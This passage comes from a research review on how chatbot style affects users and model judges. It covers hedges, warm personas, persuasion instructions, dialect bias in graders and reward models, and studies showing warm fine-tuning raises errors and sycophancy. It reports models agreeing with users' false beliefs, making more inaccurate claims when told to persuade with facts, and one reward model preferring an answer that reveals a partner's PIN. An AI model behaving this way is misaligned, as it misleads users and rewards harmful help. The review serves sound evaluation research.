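An invented example shows how much the placement of hedges matters. Suppose three chatbots each answer 100 questions and get 70 right. Users accept 90% of unhedged answers and 10% of hedged ones, roughly as in the first Marvin game. The first chatbot hedges mostly when it is wrong, on 24 of its 30 wrong answers and 6 of its 70 right ones. The second also hedges 30 answers, but at random, on 9 wrong answers and 21 right ones. The third has a confident persona and never hedges.

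| Hedges | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | All answers accepted | Points under Marvin's rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Track mistakes | 58.2 | 7.8 | 66 | 50.4 |
| Placed at random | 46.2 | 19.8 | 66 | 26.4 |
| None | 63.0 | 27.0 | 90 | 36.0 |

Users rely on the first two chatbots at the same rate, but they accept two and a half times as many wrong answers from the second. A study that measured only reliance would find no difference between them. Random hedges are worse than none here because they lead users to reject too many right answers. The confident persona does harm by removing useful warnings. If it replaces the first chatbot, users accept about 19 more wrong answers, although the answers are the same.

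An experiment in *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) suggests that useful hedges are possible but hard to produce. In it, 210 people read exchanges in which an AI had to place a puzzle piece as instructed and then reported back. They rated, from 0 to 100, how likely the AI was to have placed the piece correctly. The AI had placed only 36% of the pieces correctly in the puzzles the exchanges came from.

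The average rating was 77.6 for generic messages and 56.1 for hedged ones, close to the 53.7 from people who could see the puzzle board. People who read hedged messages were also better at telling right placements from wrong ones. In a smaller, exploratory condition, a measure of the model's own uncertainty determined when to hedge. This lowered the average rating to 61.5, closer to that of people who could see the board, but did not similarly improve people's ability to tell right placements from wrong ones.

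More detail also lowered belief in this experiment. When the AI described what it had done, the rating fell to 67.3, although it seemed just as confident as with generic messages. Steyvers and colleagues found the opposite for longer explanations. Perhaps readers can compare a description of a puzzle piece with the instruction, but find it hard to check an explanation of an exam answer without knowing the subject. If so, the effect of length depends on whether the extra words help the reader find a mistake.

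### Friendly openings and warm wording

In another experiment in *Rel-A.I*, 50 people played with two agents that used the same confidence phrases. One of them began half of its answers with a greeting, such as "I'm happy to help!" or "Thank you for the question!". On average, the greetings raised warmth ratings by 33% and competence ratings by 8%, but reliance by only 1.7%. The effect on reliance ranged from 0.1% for "I'm here to help" to 2.9% for "I'm happy to help!".

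According to the paper's abstract, people rely 30% more on models they perceive as more competent. This much larger figure comes from grouping users by how competent they found the friendly agent and comparing how much each group relied on it, so it doesn't measure the effect of a greeting. People who are generally impressed by AI would both rate the agent as competent and rely on it more, with or without a greeting.

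Warmth may have more influence when the answer confirms something the user already believes. *Trade-offs in Social-Norm Framings for Health Chatbots* (2025) tested several chatbot voices on ASHAs, community health workers in India. Overall, the workers followed 84.7% of correct answers and 58.7% of incorrect ones. On easy questions, such as when a vaccination is due, a chatbot that spoke like a friendly colleague encouraged them to agree quickly. One worker said she "didn't stop to think" when it confirmed her answer in a friendly way.

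With a chatbot that spoke for the health department, the workers followed 90.5% of correct answers and only 9.1% of incorrect ones. The official tone seems to have made them think harder. But the two chatbots differed in apparent authority as well as warmth. The estimated reduction in overreliance was also imprecise (−2.53, standard error 1.16), so the true reduction could be much smaller.

Users rarely mention warmth as a reason for trusting a chatbot. In *The Decision to Verify* (2026), only seven of about 200 participants brought it up. Three said it increased their trust and four mentioned it as a negative, including one who complained that the chatbot was often wrong "despite its very cheerful and enthusiastic demeanor". That complaint suggests that users who discover mistakes may hold the cheerfulness against the chatbot. The small number of comments doesn't rule out a wider effect,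 since people may not notice what influences them.

### An instruction to use more facts

A single instruction to a chatbot can change both what people believe and how accurate the chatbot is. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) ran three experiments with 76,977 adults in the United Kingdom. Most discussed a political issue with one of 19 language models, which tried to persuade them of a position. These participants rated their agreement with that position from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation.

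The researchers randomly gave each model one of eight instructions. The basic one was only to be as persuasive as possible. The information instruction was, in the paper's summary, to focus on "presenting lots of high-quality facts, evidence, and information". Others were to tell stories, appeal to the person's moral values or draw out the person's views before arguing.

The information instruction moved opinions the most, by 10.60 points compared with a control group, while the basic instruction moved them by 8.34. Instructions to appeal to moral values or to draw out the person's views first both moved opinions less than the basic instruction did.

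The information instruction also made some models less accurate, even though it asked for high-quality facts. For the March 2025 version of GPT-4o, 62% of claims were accurate under this instruction and 78% under the others. GPT-4.5's accuracy fell from 70% to 56% in one experiment and from 82% to 72% in another. GPT-4o also made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation under the information instruction, up from fewer than 10. By a rough calculation, each person therefore read about 16 accurate claims and 9 or 10 inaccurate ones, compared with at most 8 accurate and 2 inaccurate ones otherwise.

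An instruction to use many facts changes an argument's content as well as its style, so a formal or friendly voice may not have the same effect. Participants rated their agreement with a political position rather than the truth of each claim, and someone can come to support a policy without believing everything said in its favour.

The accuracy figures come from a judge model, a version of GPT-4o with web search, which scored each claim from 0 to 100. The researchers counted claims scoring above 50 as accurate. On a sample of 198 messages, the judge's scores agreed well with those of two professional fact-checkers (a correlation of 0.84), but all of those messages came from the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. The judge may have made different mistakes with newer models or with messages full of claims, so the actual drop in accuracy may be larger or smaller than the reported one.

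Hackenburg and colleagues think the inaccurate claims were a by-product of making more claims and did not themselves make the models more persuasive. When they told one model, Llama 3.1 405B, to use made-up information, it became no more persuasive, but its share of inaccurate claims rose by only 2.5 percentage points, too little for a strong test. The better evidence is that, across all the experimental conditions, the number of inaccurate claims did not predict persuasion once the researchers accounted for the total number of claims.

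The number of claims also seems to matter when people do the persuading. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) found that the number of claims predicted how persuasive both humans and AI were, and that the AI was no more persuasive than humans when the researchers limited how much it could write. Arguments with more claims are usually longer, so either the claims or the length could be what persuades people. Researchers could test this by comparing messages of the same length, some with more claims and others padded with words that add none.

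## How model judges score the same answer in different styles

Model judges, like the one that scored claims for Hackenburg and colleagues, now grade many kinds of work, including exam essays and chatbot answers. A judge whose scores shift with style can therefore distort many results.

### What a model judge reads

A model judge's prompt contains a question, the answer to grade, and a rubric that explains what to look for and what each score means. Some prompts add a reference answer, such as "fungus" for the question "What do leafcutter ants grow?" The judge might reply yes or no, or give a score from 1 to 10. In pairwise judging, it reads two answers to the same question and picks the better one.

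Some judges produce numbers instead of text. A reward model, like the scoring model in Zhou and colleagues' study of hedges, gives each answer a single score based on what people prefer. Developers use these scores to train chatbots. A typed decision model, a newer design, returns a probability for each option, such as "A is better" and "B is better".

Style can affect a model judge's score in several ways. The rubric may include depth, creativity and level of detail as well as accuracy. Unusual phrasing or hedging can make it harder to identify what an answer claims. The judge may also have learned to associate a style with poor work. A lower score for style is a bias only when the rubric doesn't cover style.

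### Slang, grammar errors and non-native phrasing

For *Implicit Grading Bias in Large Language Models*, Jadhav, Danve and Shaw (2026) wrote 60 good answers in standard academic English. Twenty answered mathematics questions, 20 were Python programs and 20 were short essays on social topics. They then wrote three versions of each answer, one with grammar errors, one in slang and one in phrasing typical of non-native speakers. One slang answer began "u gotta subtract 5 from both sides" and ended "boom x = 4".

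Two open models, Meta's Llama 3.3 70B and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 72B, graded all 240 answers from 1 to 10. The prompt told them not to penalise grammar, spelling, writing style, informal language or non-standard English.

Both models marked the rewritten essays down anyway. Llama deducted an average of 1.90 points for slang, 1.35 for non-native phrasing and 0.60 for grammar errors. Qwen deducted 1.20, 0.90 and 0.30 points respectively. Llama's penalty for slang varied little between essays. The published effect size implies a standard deviation of only about 0.45 points, so most essays must have lost about two points.

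Mathematics and programming scores hardly changed with style. The largest drop was 0.40 points, when Qwen graded mathematics answers written in non-native phrasing. This was the only significant result among the twelve comparisons in these subjects, but with just 20 answers per subject, the study could have missed other small penalties.

The models' scores correlated only weakly with the human scores that Jadhav and colleagues had assigned, at 0.32 for Llama and 0.34 for Qwen. In mathematics the correlation was about zero, because both models gave nearly every answer close to full marks. Marks that high had plenty of room to fall, so they don't explain why slang lowered them so little.

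Every answer in the study was good, so the results can't show whether slang makes a judge more or less likely to accept a mistake. Nobody outside the team scored the essays, and each question had only one human score rather than one for each style. A person might also have marked the slang essays down, perhaps because the rewriting had dropped a qualification from the argument. An essay's score reflects how well it argues, so a drop of 1.90 points doesn't mean that Llama judged its factual claims less likely to be true.

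### Hedges with and without a reference answer

In an older test, judges decided directly whether answers were correct. *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024) introduced EMBER, a set of 2,000 answers to factual questions, each with a reference answer and a human verdict on whether it was right. GPT-4o added either a hedge such as "I'm not sure" or a strengthener such as "I am certain" to each answer. In a second part of the test, the judge saw 823 pairs of one correct and one incorrect answer and had to pick the correct one without a reference.

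The verdict switch rate is the share of a judge's verdicts that change, in either direction, when the phrase is added. The first two columns of figures below cover 844 correct GPT-4 answers, and the third covers the pairs.

| Judge | Strengthener, with reference | Hedge, with reference | Hedge on the correct answer of a pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 5.1% | 47.4% | 30.8% |
| Llama 3 70B | 1.2% | 4.2% | 16.7% |
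| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 7.3% | 8.8% | 19.7% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 3.8% | 3.2% | 6.8% |
| GPT-4o | 2.7% | 19.8% | 5.6% |

Hedges changed more verdicts than strengtheners for every judge except GPT-4 Turbo. Judges that were consistent in one format were not always consistent in the other. GPT-4o was the most consistent of the five on pairs of answers, but when it graded against a reference answer, hedges changed a fifth of its verdicts on correct answers.

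Hedges made GPT-4o stricter when judging GPT-4's answers and somewhat worse at telling right answers from wrong ones. Without hedges, it accepted 92.7% of the correct answers and 17.9% of the 156 wrong ones. With hedges, those rates fell to 73.7% and 11.4%. In signal detection terms, bias (c) rose from −0.27 to +0.29 and sensitivity (d′) fell from about 2.4 to 1.8.

Hedges and strengtheners barely changed how accurately human graders scored answers. Nine people, three for each version, graded 100 answers each using reference answers. Their accuracy was 87.3% for plain answers, 87.3% with strengtheners and 87.0% with hedges. These graders only had to compare each answer with a reference, but people without an answer key do rely less on a chatbot when its answers contain hedges.

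Some hedges were strong enough to change the meaning of an answer. About 10% of the hedges were "I cannot provide a definitive answer", which sounds like a refusal, and 7% were "seems unlikely", which could reverse a claim. Judges that rejected such answers may have been influenced by the change in meaning as well as the style, although the human graders mostly accepted similar wording.

Hedges could also change which of two chatbots a model judge preferred. Llama 3 70B preferred GPT-4o's answers to GPT-3.5 Turbo's 58.6% of the time, but only 22.8% once GPT-4o's answers had hedges. Both answers could be right, or both wrong, so preferring the more confident one was not always a mistake. That preference would still put a chatbot that admits uncertainty at a disadvantage on a leaderboard.

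The five judges in EMBER are several generations old, so their switch rates are mainly of historical interest. The newer comparisons below test formatting, length, tone and citations instead of hedges.

### Markdown formatting

Soumik (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, gave five judges pairs of answers with the same content. One answer used markdown (markup for headings, bullet points and bold text), and the other was plain prose. The judges could declare a tie, which was always the right verdict. Soumik measured style bias as the share of verdicts for markdown minus the share for plain prose, so 0 means no overall preference.

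Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.76, Gemini 2.5 Flash 0.72, Claude Sonnet 4 0.68 and Llama 3.3 70B 0.40. GPT-4o was almost neutral at 0.10. Whether a preference for markdown is a bias depends partly on whether markdown makes an answer easier to read, so Soumik had two people compare 30 of the pairs. They chose markdown 57% of the time. On the same pairs, GPT-4o chose it 53% of the time, and the other four judges chose it between 73% and 97% of the time.

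The human preference is based on 60 judgments, so it could be anywhere from about 44% to 70%. That whole range is still below the lowest of the four judges' scores. Soumik did not compare formal with casual wording, so these scores can't be applied to a persona's register. But a chatty persona that writes in plain paragraphs might lose to one that writes in bullet points, even if the judge doesn't mind chattiness.

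Soumik also padded answers to nearly three times their length without adding new facts. Llama and the two Gemini models tended to prefer the padded version, with scores from 0.24 to 0.44. GPT-4o was neutral (−0.04) and Claude slightly preferred the shorter one (−0.12). When the longer answer was more complete, all five judges chose it at least 88% of the time.

### Tone, citations and padding with current judges

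Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff tested eight typed decision models and seven language models as pairwise judges in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (October 2026). Five of the language models were recent: GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5, Claude Haiku 5.5, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Qwen3.8-27B. They cost about 37 times as much per judgment as the typed decision models, so cheaper judges could make automated grading much more common.

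A judge may change its verdict when it simply receives the same prompt again. To separate this from the effect of style, Lukassen and colleagues sent each original prompt twice and calculated the "excess":

E = CR − RR

CR is the share of verdicts that stay the same when the prompt is repeated, and RR is the share that stay the same when the style changes. If 10 of 100 verdicts change on repetition and 26 change with the new style, the excess is 16 in 100.

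The excess can understate the effect of style but not overstate it. In this example, the style might really change 20 of the 100 verdicts. Chance would turn about 2 of those 20 back and change about 8 of the other 80, leaving about 26 changed verdicts (18 + 8). Lukassen and colleagues call an effect a bias only when its whole 95% interval lies above 5 in 100.

The tests of tone and length used pairs of correct answers, one clearer and more coherent than the other. GPT-4-Turbo rewrote one of the two in a cheerful, sad, angry or fearful tone, or padded it with redundant phrases. The citation test used a different dataset, whose makers had labelled one answer in each pair as better. GPT-4-Turbo added an invented book, web address or quotation to one of the two answers. The table shows how often the judges chose the better answer. The figures for the recent language models and the typed decision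 models are medians.

| Change | Judge | No change | Change to the better answer | Change to the worse answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emotional tone | Recent language models | 97% | 30% | 99% |
| | Typed decision models | 99% | 42% | 100% |
| | GPT-3.5 Turbo | 87% | 71% | 82% |
| Invented citation | Recent language models | 67% | 31% | 89% |
| | Typed decision models | 66% | 41% | 81% |
| | GPT-3.5 Turbo | 59% | 65% | 47% |
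| Padding | Recent language models | 97% | 85% | 98% |
| | Typed decision models | 99% | 94% | 99% |
| | GPT-3.5 Turbo | 86% | 95% | 72% |

Tone had the largest effect. Its excess was 29 to 38 in 100 for every recent language model, even though half the rewrites changed the worse answer, where tone made almost no difference. When the better answer was made angry, the median recent model changed 80% of its verdicts. The prompt asked which answer was more helpful, so a judge had good reason to reject some of the angry ones, such as a reply that began "Seriously? Do I have to spell it out for you?"

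A cheerful tone is closer to what a warm persona would use, and it changed 44% of verdicts. But both answers were correct, so the changes don't show that the judges rated the cheerful one as less true.

The rewriting may also have made some answers less clear. Some rewrites changed almost every judge's verdict and others almost none. The choice of prompt accounted for about 90% of the variation among the language models. Lukassen and colleagues point out that only human judgments of the same answers could show whether the judges are too sensitive to tone or the rewrites changed the answers too much.

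The original answers also differed in style. GPT-4-Turbo wrote the dataset's second answers under instructions to make them correct but less clear and satisfying. One published example used slang ("it's like the pen's a dollar, dude"), and another was absurdly formal, calling a longer walk "an elongated duration of ambulation". When a recent judge picked the better answer, it may therefore have been rejecting the other for its odd register as well as its poor organisation.

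The recent judges strongly disliked the invented citations, whereas GPT-3.5 Turbo had tended to favour them. The recent judges' distrust may be sensible, because some of the sources were implausible. For example, one quotation about the last step in a bird's development, leaving the nest, was attributed to Nelson Mandela. A test with real citations would show whether the judges recognise fabrications or mark down any answer that cites a source.

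The results for padding also reversed. GPT-3.5 Turbo favoured it, but all five recent language models were biased against it when the better answer was padded, with an excess of 10 to 19 in 100, despite an instruction to ignore length. People in Steyvers and colleagues' experiments had more confidence in longer explanations, so a model judge's reaction to length is a poor guide to how users will react.

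The judges also responded to content. When GPT-4-Turbo replaced the reasoning in the better answer with nonsense but kept the correct result, the recent language models switched to the other answer 89% to 97% of the time.

Style can also shift a typed decision model's probability without changing its verdict. In the tests of tone and of citations added to the worse answer, the median model kept its verdict but moved its probability by more than 10 points on roughly a fifth of prompts. A developer who used these probabilities to train a chatbot would pass these smaller shifts on to it, as well as the changes in verdict.

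### What models infer about a writer

Models also draw conclusions about people from how they write. In *Large Language Models Discriminate Against Speakers of German Dialects*, Bui, Holtermann and colleagues (2025) paired 350 Wikipedia texts in seven German dialects with standard German translations. They asked ten models to assign adjectives such as "scholarly" and "illiterate" to the two writers in each pair. A score of 1 means a model always followed the stereotype, and 0 means it showed no pattern.

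GPT-5 Mini scored 1.0 on education, so it gave every "uneducated" adjective to the dialect writer and every "educated" one to the standard writer. In a second task, models recommended jobs, such as farmworker and psychiatrist, for the two writers. GPT-5 Mini scored 0.91, which means it gave the dialect writer the job that needed less education about 95% of the time.

These scores measure how consistent a stereotype is, not how strong it is. The model had to assign each adjective to one writer or the other, so it could score 1 even if it judged the dialect writer only slightly less educated. Like Lambert's scales, the adjectives also describe a person rather than a claim, so a judge could call a writer uneducated and still mark the answer as correct.

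Register can mislead models about a writer's age. Lee (2026), in *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?*, showed six models three students' handwritten answers to a question about happiness, along with the writers' ages and genders in random order. The 17-year-old boy wrote the most formal and hedged answer, which called happiness "a concept that has numerous interpretations". The 45-year-old man mentioned season tickets for ice hockey.

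Claude Fable 5 attributed the boy's answer to one of the adults in 8% of trials, GPT-5.6 Sol in 50% and DeepSeek V4 in 90%. Random matching would be wrong 67% of the time. Lee also added a sentence asking the models to consider that writers may adapt to their audience. This helped two models but had no detectable effect on the three weakest. The study used only three texts, chosen because they didn't fit the stereotype, so it can't show how often models make this mistake with ordinary writing.

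Neither study examined whether the writer's statements were true. Lukassen and colleagues tested whether information about a writer affects judgments of an answer by adding notes such as "Assistant A identifies as Black" to their prompts. These notes changed no more verdicts than a note identifying the assistant as a software engineer. By contrast, Bui and colleagues found that naming a writer's dialect usually produced stronger stereotypes than showing a sample of it. A label may affect how a model describes a person without affecting how it grades their answers. But the two studies used different groups and mostly different models, and a one-line note is a poor substitute for an identity that shows throughout a text.

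### Reward models and African American English

In *Rejected Dialects*, Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025) tested how dialect affects the scores that 17 reward models give to answers. They used 1,843 questions, each with a preferred and a rejected answer. They used software to rewrite the questions and both answers in African American English, applying rules for grammar and for spellings that suggest pronunciation.

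All 17 models chose the preferred answer less often in the dialect version, by an average of 4 percentage points, and 12 of the drops were statistically significant. The models had become worse at telling the two answers apart. A bias toward standard English could not explain the drop, because both answers were in the same dialect. One model chose a refusal when the prompt asked for a partner's iPhone PIN in standard English, but chose an answer that revealed the number when the prompt was "What my partner iPhone PIN?"

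In a second test, Mire and colleagues compared reward models' scores for the same text in standard English and African American English. On the software's rewrites, all 17 models scored standard English higher, by 0.44 to 1.03 standard deviations. On 2,365 pairs of texts written by people, only six models scored standard English significantly higher, while nine scored African American English significantly higher.

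The paper's abstract says that reward models "frequently disprefer" African American English, which is true of the rewrites but not of most models' scores for human writing. The rewrites may have sounded unnatural. Speakers of the dialect rated the spelling rules only 3.01 out of 5 for naturalness, and Finch and colleagues' raters also objected to heavy respelling. The human texts were mostly tweets, which the models scored without a user's question before them, so dialect may have suited them better than it suited answers to a user. A fairer test would have speakers of the dialect write answers to users' questions.

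Even that test would measure preference rather than truth, because a reward model's score combines helpfulness, safety, tone and accuracy, and any of these could lower it.

### Whether training text explains the bias

Jadhav and colleagues suggest that models learn from their training text to penalise slang. Most of that text is formal, and slang appears mainly in places such as forums and user reviews, so a model may associate slang with poor content. They did not test this explanation, but other studies offer some evidence.

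Dialect is less familiar to models than standard English. *Analyzing Dialectical Biases in LLMs for Knowledge and Reasoning Benchmarks* (2025) measured perplexity, which is higher when a text is less predictable to a model, and found that it rose when questions changed from standard English to another variety. Perplexity rose most for Singaporean English, which also caused the largest drop in the accuracy of models' answers. But these models were not grading answers written in dialect.

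To test whether unfamiliarity explains the bias against dialect, Bui and colleagues changed about half the words in standard German texts by adding typing errors or by replacing, inserting and deleting words. For every trait except friendliness, the models showed a stronger bias against dialect than against the altered texts. The models had apparently learned something specific to dialect, which fits an association with its speakers better than unfamiliarity alone.

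Other results are harder to explain by saying that models associate non-standard language with poor quality. *The Dialect Tax* (2026) had reward models score words and word fragments that appeared only in dialect texts or only in standard ones. The dialect ones scored higher in all but one combination of model and dialect. Individual dialect words therefore do not seem to cause the penalty, but grammar or whole sentences still could, because this test did not score full answers.

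Qwen penalised non-native phrasing in essays less than Llama did, but it was also more lenient with slang and grammar errors, by at least as large a proportion. In mathematics, Qwen significantly penalised non-native phrasing and Llama did not. These results look more like general leniency about essays than a benefit of multilingual training, though Jadhav and colleagues suggest that Qwen penalised non-native phrasing less because its training text included more languages.

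Model judges may also get their style preferences from later training on human choices, which might also explain why chatbots seldom hedge. GPT-3.5 Turbo favoured padding, while recent judges mark it down, probably more because developers have changed how they train models than because the available text has changed. Separating the two sources would require training otherwise identical models on different text or different human choices, which none of these studies did.

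### Instructions, reference answers and checkable tasks

Telling a judge to ignore style doesn't reliably work. Jadhav and colleagues' models penalised slang despite two explicit instructions to ignore style, and Lukassen and colleagues' judges penalised padding despite being told to ignore length. Neither study tested judges without these instructions, so the instructions may have reduced the bias without removing it.

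In EMBER, warning judges that expressions of certainty "may be deceiving" or asking them to reason step by step made them less sensitive to those expressions, but neither prompt removed the effect. In Soumik's study, step-by-step reasoning also lowered the preference for markdown, from 0.68 to 0.49 for Claude Sonnet 4 and from 0.76 to 0.60 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The recent language models in Lukassen and colleagues' study wrote a short explanation before each verdict, but tone still changed many of their choices.

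A reference answer helps a judge only if the judge uses it. In EMBER, hedges changed 4.2% of Llama 3 70B's verdicts on correct answers and 19.8% of GPT-4o's, although both had the same references. EMBER didn't test the same answers without references, so it can't show how much the references helped.

Checkable answers seem to limit the effect of style most when the judge is asked only about correctness. Jadhav and colleagues asked about correctness and found that slang made little difference in mathematics. Lukassen and colleagues' test of tone also used many mathematical questions, but the judge had to choose the better of two correct answers, so style could decide the result. EMBER is a partial exception, because hedges changed verdicts even though its questions had definite answers. A hedge may be harder to ignore than slang because it concerns whether the answer is right.

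These results are a reason to measure a persona's error rate by asking judges whether each answer matches a reference, rather than which answer is better. None of the 2026 studies gave judges reference answers along with both true and false claims in slang, dialect or a warm voice, so the size of the bias that remains when judges have a reference is unknown.

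## Whether training a model to sound warm makes it less accurate

Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) trained five language models to sound warmer and found that they gave more wrong answers. Their *Nature* paper, *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, is the best-known study of how a voice affects a model's error rate. In October 2026, Shi, Mehreen and colleagues replied in *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability* that training on the same kind of conversations harmed models even without a change in tone.

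### How the models became warmer

Ibrahim and colleagues started with about 100,000 ChatGPT conversations that users had shared online. They sorted these into six types, such as factual questions, requests for advice and refusals, and sampled each type equally to get 1,617 conversations containing 3,667 answers. GPT-4o then rewrote every answer as if the user's closest friend were speaking. The researchers told it to keep all the facts and to add empathy, reassurance and validation of the user's feelings. They also told it to use a relaxed, informal style with contractions and plenty of "we", so the warm voice was also casual.

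The researchers compared 50 of the rewritten answers with the originals. Even if all 50 had kept their content, as many as 6% of the full set, or about 200 answers, could have lost or changed a fact. Training a model on such answers might make it vaguer as well as warmer.

They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B and 70B, Mistral-Small, Qwen 2.5 32B and GPT-4o on the rewritten conversations. To check that the training had made the models warmer, they used an older language model to measure how much more likely each answer was to follow "My friend said" than "The stranger said". Human raters also found the new answers warmer.

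The original and warm versions of each model then answered the same questions in free text. The researchers took 500 questions each from TriviaQA (general knowledge), TruthfulQA (questions that invite common misconceptions) and MedQA (medical exam questions, reworded as messages about a relative). A set of 125 more, called Disinfo, covered conspiracy theories and similar falsehoods.

Errors rose by 8.6 percentage points on MedQA, 8.4 on TruthfulQA, 5.4 on Disinfo and 4.9 on TriviaQA. The plain average is 6.8 points. The average was 7.43 points in a regression that controlled for differences between models and question sets.

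### Why the headline figures are higher

The paper's abstract gives a rise of 10 to 30 points, and even the low end of that range is above the average. An earlier version, *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, 2025), helps to explain the gap, though a few of its figures differ slightly from the final ones. It lists each model's accuracy for nine kinds of message, with and without a false belief. One kind was the plain question, and the others added a remark about the user's mood, their relationship with the chatbot or the stakes.

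That makes 90 combinations of model and message. Accuracy fell by 10 points or more in about a third of them, mostly with Mistral-Small or Qwen, and the largest fall was 27.5 points. The abstract's range therefore describes the worse cases rather than the typical one. The table shows the average number of accuracy points each model lost after warm tuning, across the four question sets.

| Model | Plain question | Sad user | False belief | Sad user with false belief |
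|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B | 0.2 | 13.0 | 5.2 | 15.1 |
| Llama 70B | 4.8 | 11.5 | 4.5 | 10.2 |
| Mistral-Small | 15.1 | 9.2 | 13.4 | 13.9 |
| Qwen 32B | 9.7 | 20.8 | 13.2 | 27.5 |
| GPT-4o | 4.1 | 2.3 | 6.8 | 6.9 |

The models differ so much that the average is a poor predictor of what would happen to another model. If we treat the five as a sample from a larger population of models, the 95% interval for the average loss of accuracy on plain questions runs from about 0 to 14 points. The paper's own intervals are much narrower because its regression treats every answer as separate evidence, although the answers come from only five pairs of models.

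Rocher, Ibrahim and Hafner (2026) add to the confusion in the university's press release, *Friendly AI chatbots make more mistakes*, by reporting percentage-point increases as percentages. They write that warm chatbots made "between 10 and 30 per cent more mistakes" and were up to 30% less accurate. On plain questions, the average error rate rose from 18.7% to 25.4%, which is 36% more mistakes or 8% fewer correct answers. The *Nature* paper also gives a relative increase of 60.3%, which is higher because it counts each question set equally, including Disinfo, where errors rose from a very low starting point.

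### Sad users and false beliefs

In some tests, the user's message included a remark such as "I'm feeling down about everything lately." The warm models' error rate was then 11.9 percentage points higher than the originals', compared with 7.43 points higher without the remark. When the user expressed admiration for the chatbot, the gap shrank to 5.24 points. Expressions of anger, happiness or closeness made no significant difference.

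The effect of sadness was less consistent across models than the average suggests. Sadness greatly widened the gap for both Llama models and Qwen, but narrowed it for GPT-4o and Mistral-Small. A developer therefore could not assume that a warm version of a different model would do worse with sad users.

The researchers also had users state a wrong answer, for example by asking for the capital of France and adding that they thought it was London. On these questions, the warm models' error rate was 11 percentage points higher than the originals'. By a rough calculation from the earlier version's tables, it rose from about 24% to about 35%. This increase is probably the basis for the claim in the press release that warm chatbots were about 40% more likely to agree with false beliefs.

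The user's false belief accounted for only 3.4 of those 11 points, because in the same analysis warm models already made 7.6 points more errors when the user stated no belief. The 3.4-point increase is the better measure of how far warmth increased sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with users whether or not they are right. When users were both emotional and wrong, warm models made 12.1 points more errors.

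### Other possible causes

Fine-tuning can damage a model in ways unrelated to tone, so Ibrahim and colleagues tested several other explanations for the extra errors. They first gave the models MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, and GSM8K, a test of school mathematics. The warm models did about as well as the originals, except that Llama 8B lost 8.6 points on MMLU. The warm models also refused harmful requests about as often as the originals. The training had therefore not made the models less capable in general, and the extra errors appeared mainly when the models answered in their own words.

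*Open Character Training* (Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues, 2025) used a different training method to give three small models personas, including a "loving" one, and likewise found little or no effect on common benchmarks. But such benchmarks also missed most of the extra errors in the *Nature* study, so good scores on them don't show that a loving persona is harmless.

Warm answers were shorter, averaging 734 characters compared with 877. Longer answers were slightly more accurate, but adjusting for length reduced the effect of warmth only from 7.43 to 6.99 points. This adjustment may be too small because the character counts include the comfort and encouragement in each warm answer, which don't address the question.

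Refusals could also have distorted the comparison, because the researchers excluded them from every question set except Disinfo. The original Llama 70B refused 633 of 14,000 MedQA prompts, while the warm version refused 50. If the original tended to refuse the hardest questions, the warm version was scored on a harder set. But the difference is only about 4% of the prompts in one question set, and the two versions of GPT-4o refused about equally often.

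In the most informative check, the researchers had the answers in the same conversations rewritten to be direct, concise and unemotional, then fine-tuned Qwen, Llama 70B and GPT-4o on these "cold" versions. The change in error rates ranged from a 3-point rise to a 13-point fall, depending on the condition. The cold models made significantly fewer errors than the warm ones in 79% of comparisons. On plain questions in the earlier version, Llama 70B got 85.4% right after cold tuning and 73.7% after warm tuning, while Qwen got 81.4% and 73.0%.

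The cold control is weaker for GPT-4o. The researchers trained its cold version at 0.1 times the standard learning rate instead of 0.25 times, because higher rates caused sudden drops in performance. A lower rate changes the model less, so it has less opportunity to get worse. Mistral-Small, which lost the most accuracy on plain questions, had no cold version.

Finally, the researchers used a system prompt to ask three untuned models to be warm. The effects were smaller and less consistent than with fine-tuning. On plain questions in the earlier version, the prompt lowered Qwen's accuracy by 4.1 points but raised Llama 70B's by 4.4. When users stated a false belief, Qwen lost 9.3 points and Llama 70B gained 0.5.

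### How the answers were graded

GPT-4o graded the answers by comparing them with a correct and an incorrect reference answer. Its lenient instructions were to accept an answer if any part of it matched the correct one, and to reject it only if it matched the incorrect answer or contradicted the correct one.

Two of the researchers graded 235 of the factual answers. They agreed with each other on 95.7% of them, and GPT-4o agreed with one on 90.2% and the other on 86.0%. These are good rates for a model judge, but GPT-4o disagreed with each person on 10 to 14% of answers, which is more than the 7.43-point effect the study measured. The disagreements would matter little if they were equally common for warm and original answers, but the published figures combine the two, so they don't show whether this was the case.

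Part of the apparent loss of accuracy may come from the judge. In EMBER, the test of hedges described earlier, hedges lowered GPT-4o's acceptance rate for correct answers by 19 points. Some warm answers contain similar wording, such as a reminder that only a doctor can make a diagnosis. If warm tuning added hedges to a fifth of the correct answers, and GPT-4o reacted as it did in EMBER, the judge would account for about 3 points of the apparent loss. The real figure is probably smaller because the *Nature* study used more lenient instructions.

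### A control with no change of tone

The cold control changes the tone in the opposite direction, so it doesn't show what happens when the tone stays the same. Shi and colleagues added that comparison. They collected 15,870 conversations from the same source and used three models with about 8 billion parameters each: Llama 3.1, Qwen3 and a version of DeepSeek-R1. They trained one copy of each model on the original answers and another on answers rewritten with the warm prompt from the *Nature* study.

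The table gives the percentage of correct answers before training, after neutral training and after warm training.

| Test | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3 8B | DeepSeek-R1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | 74 / 65 / 65 | 82 / 73 / 76 | 73 / 70 / 71 |
| TriviaQA | 66 / 64 / 60 | 54 / 49 / 45 | 49 / 35 / 44 |
| MedQA | 59 / 57 / 56 | 66 / 63 / 62 | 68 / 58 / 59 |
| GSM8K (mathematics) | 39 / 25 / 41 | 83 / 84 / 80 | 82 / 55 / 59 |

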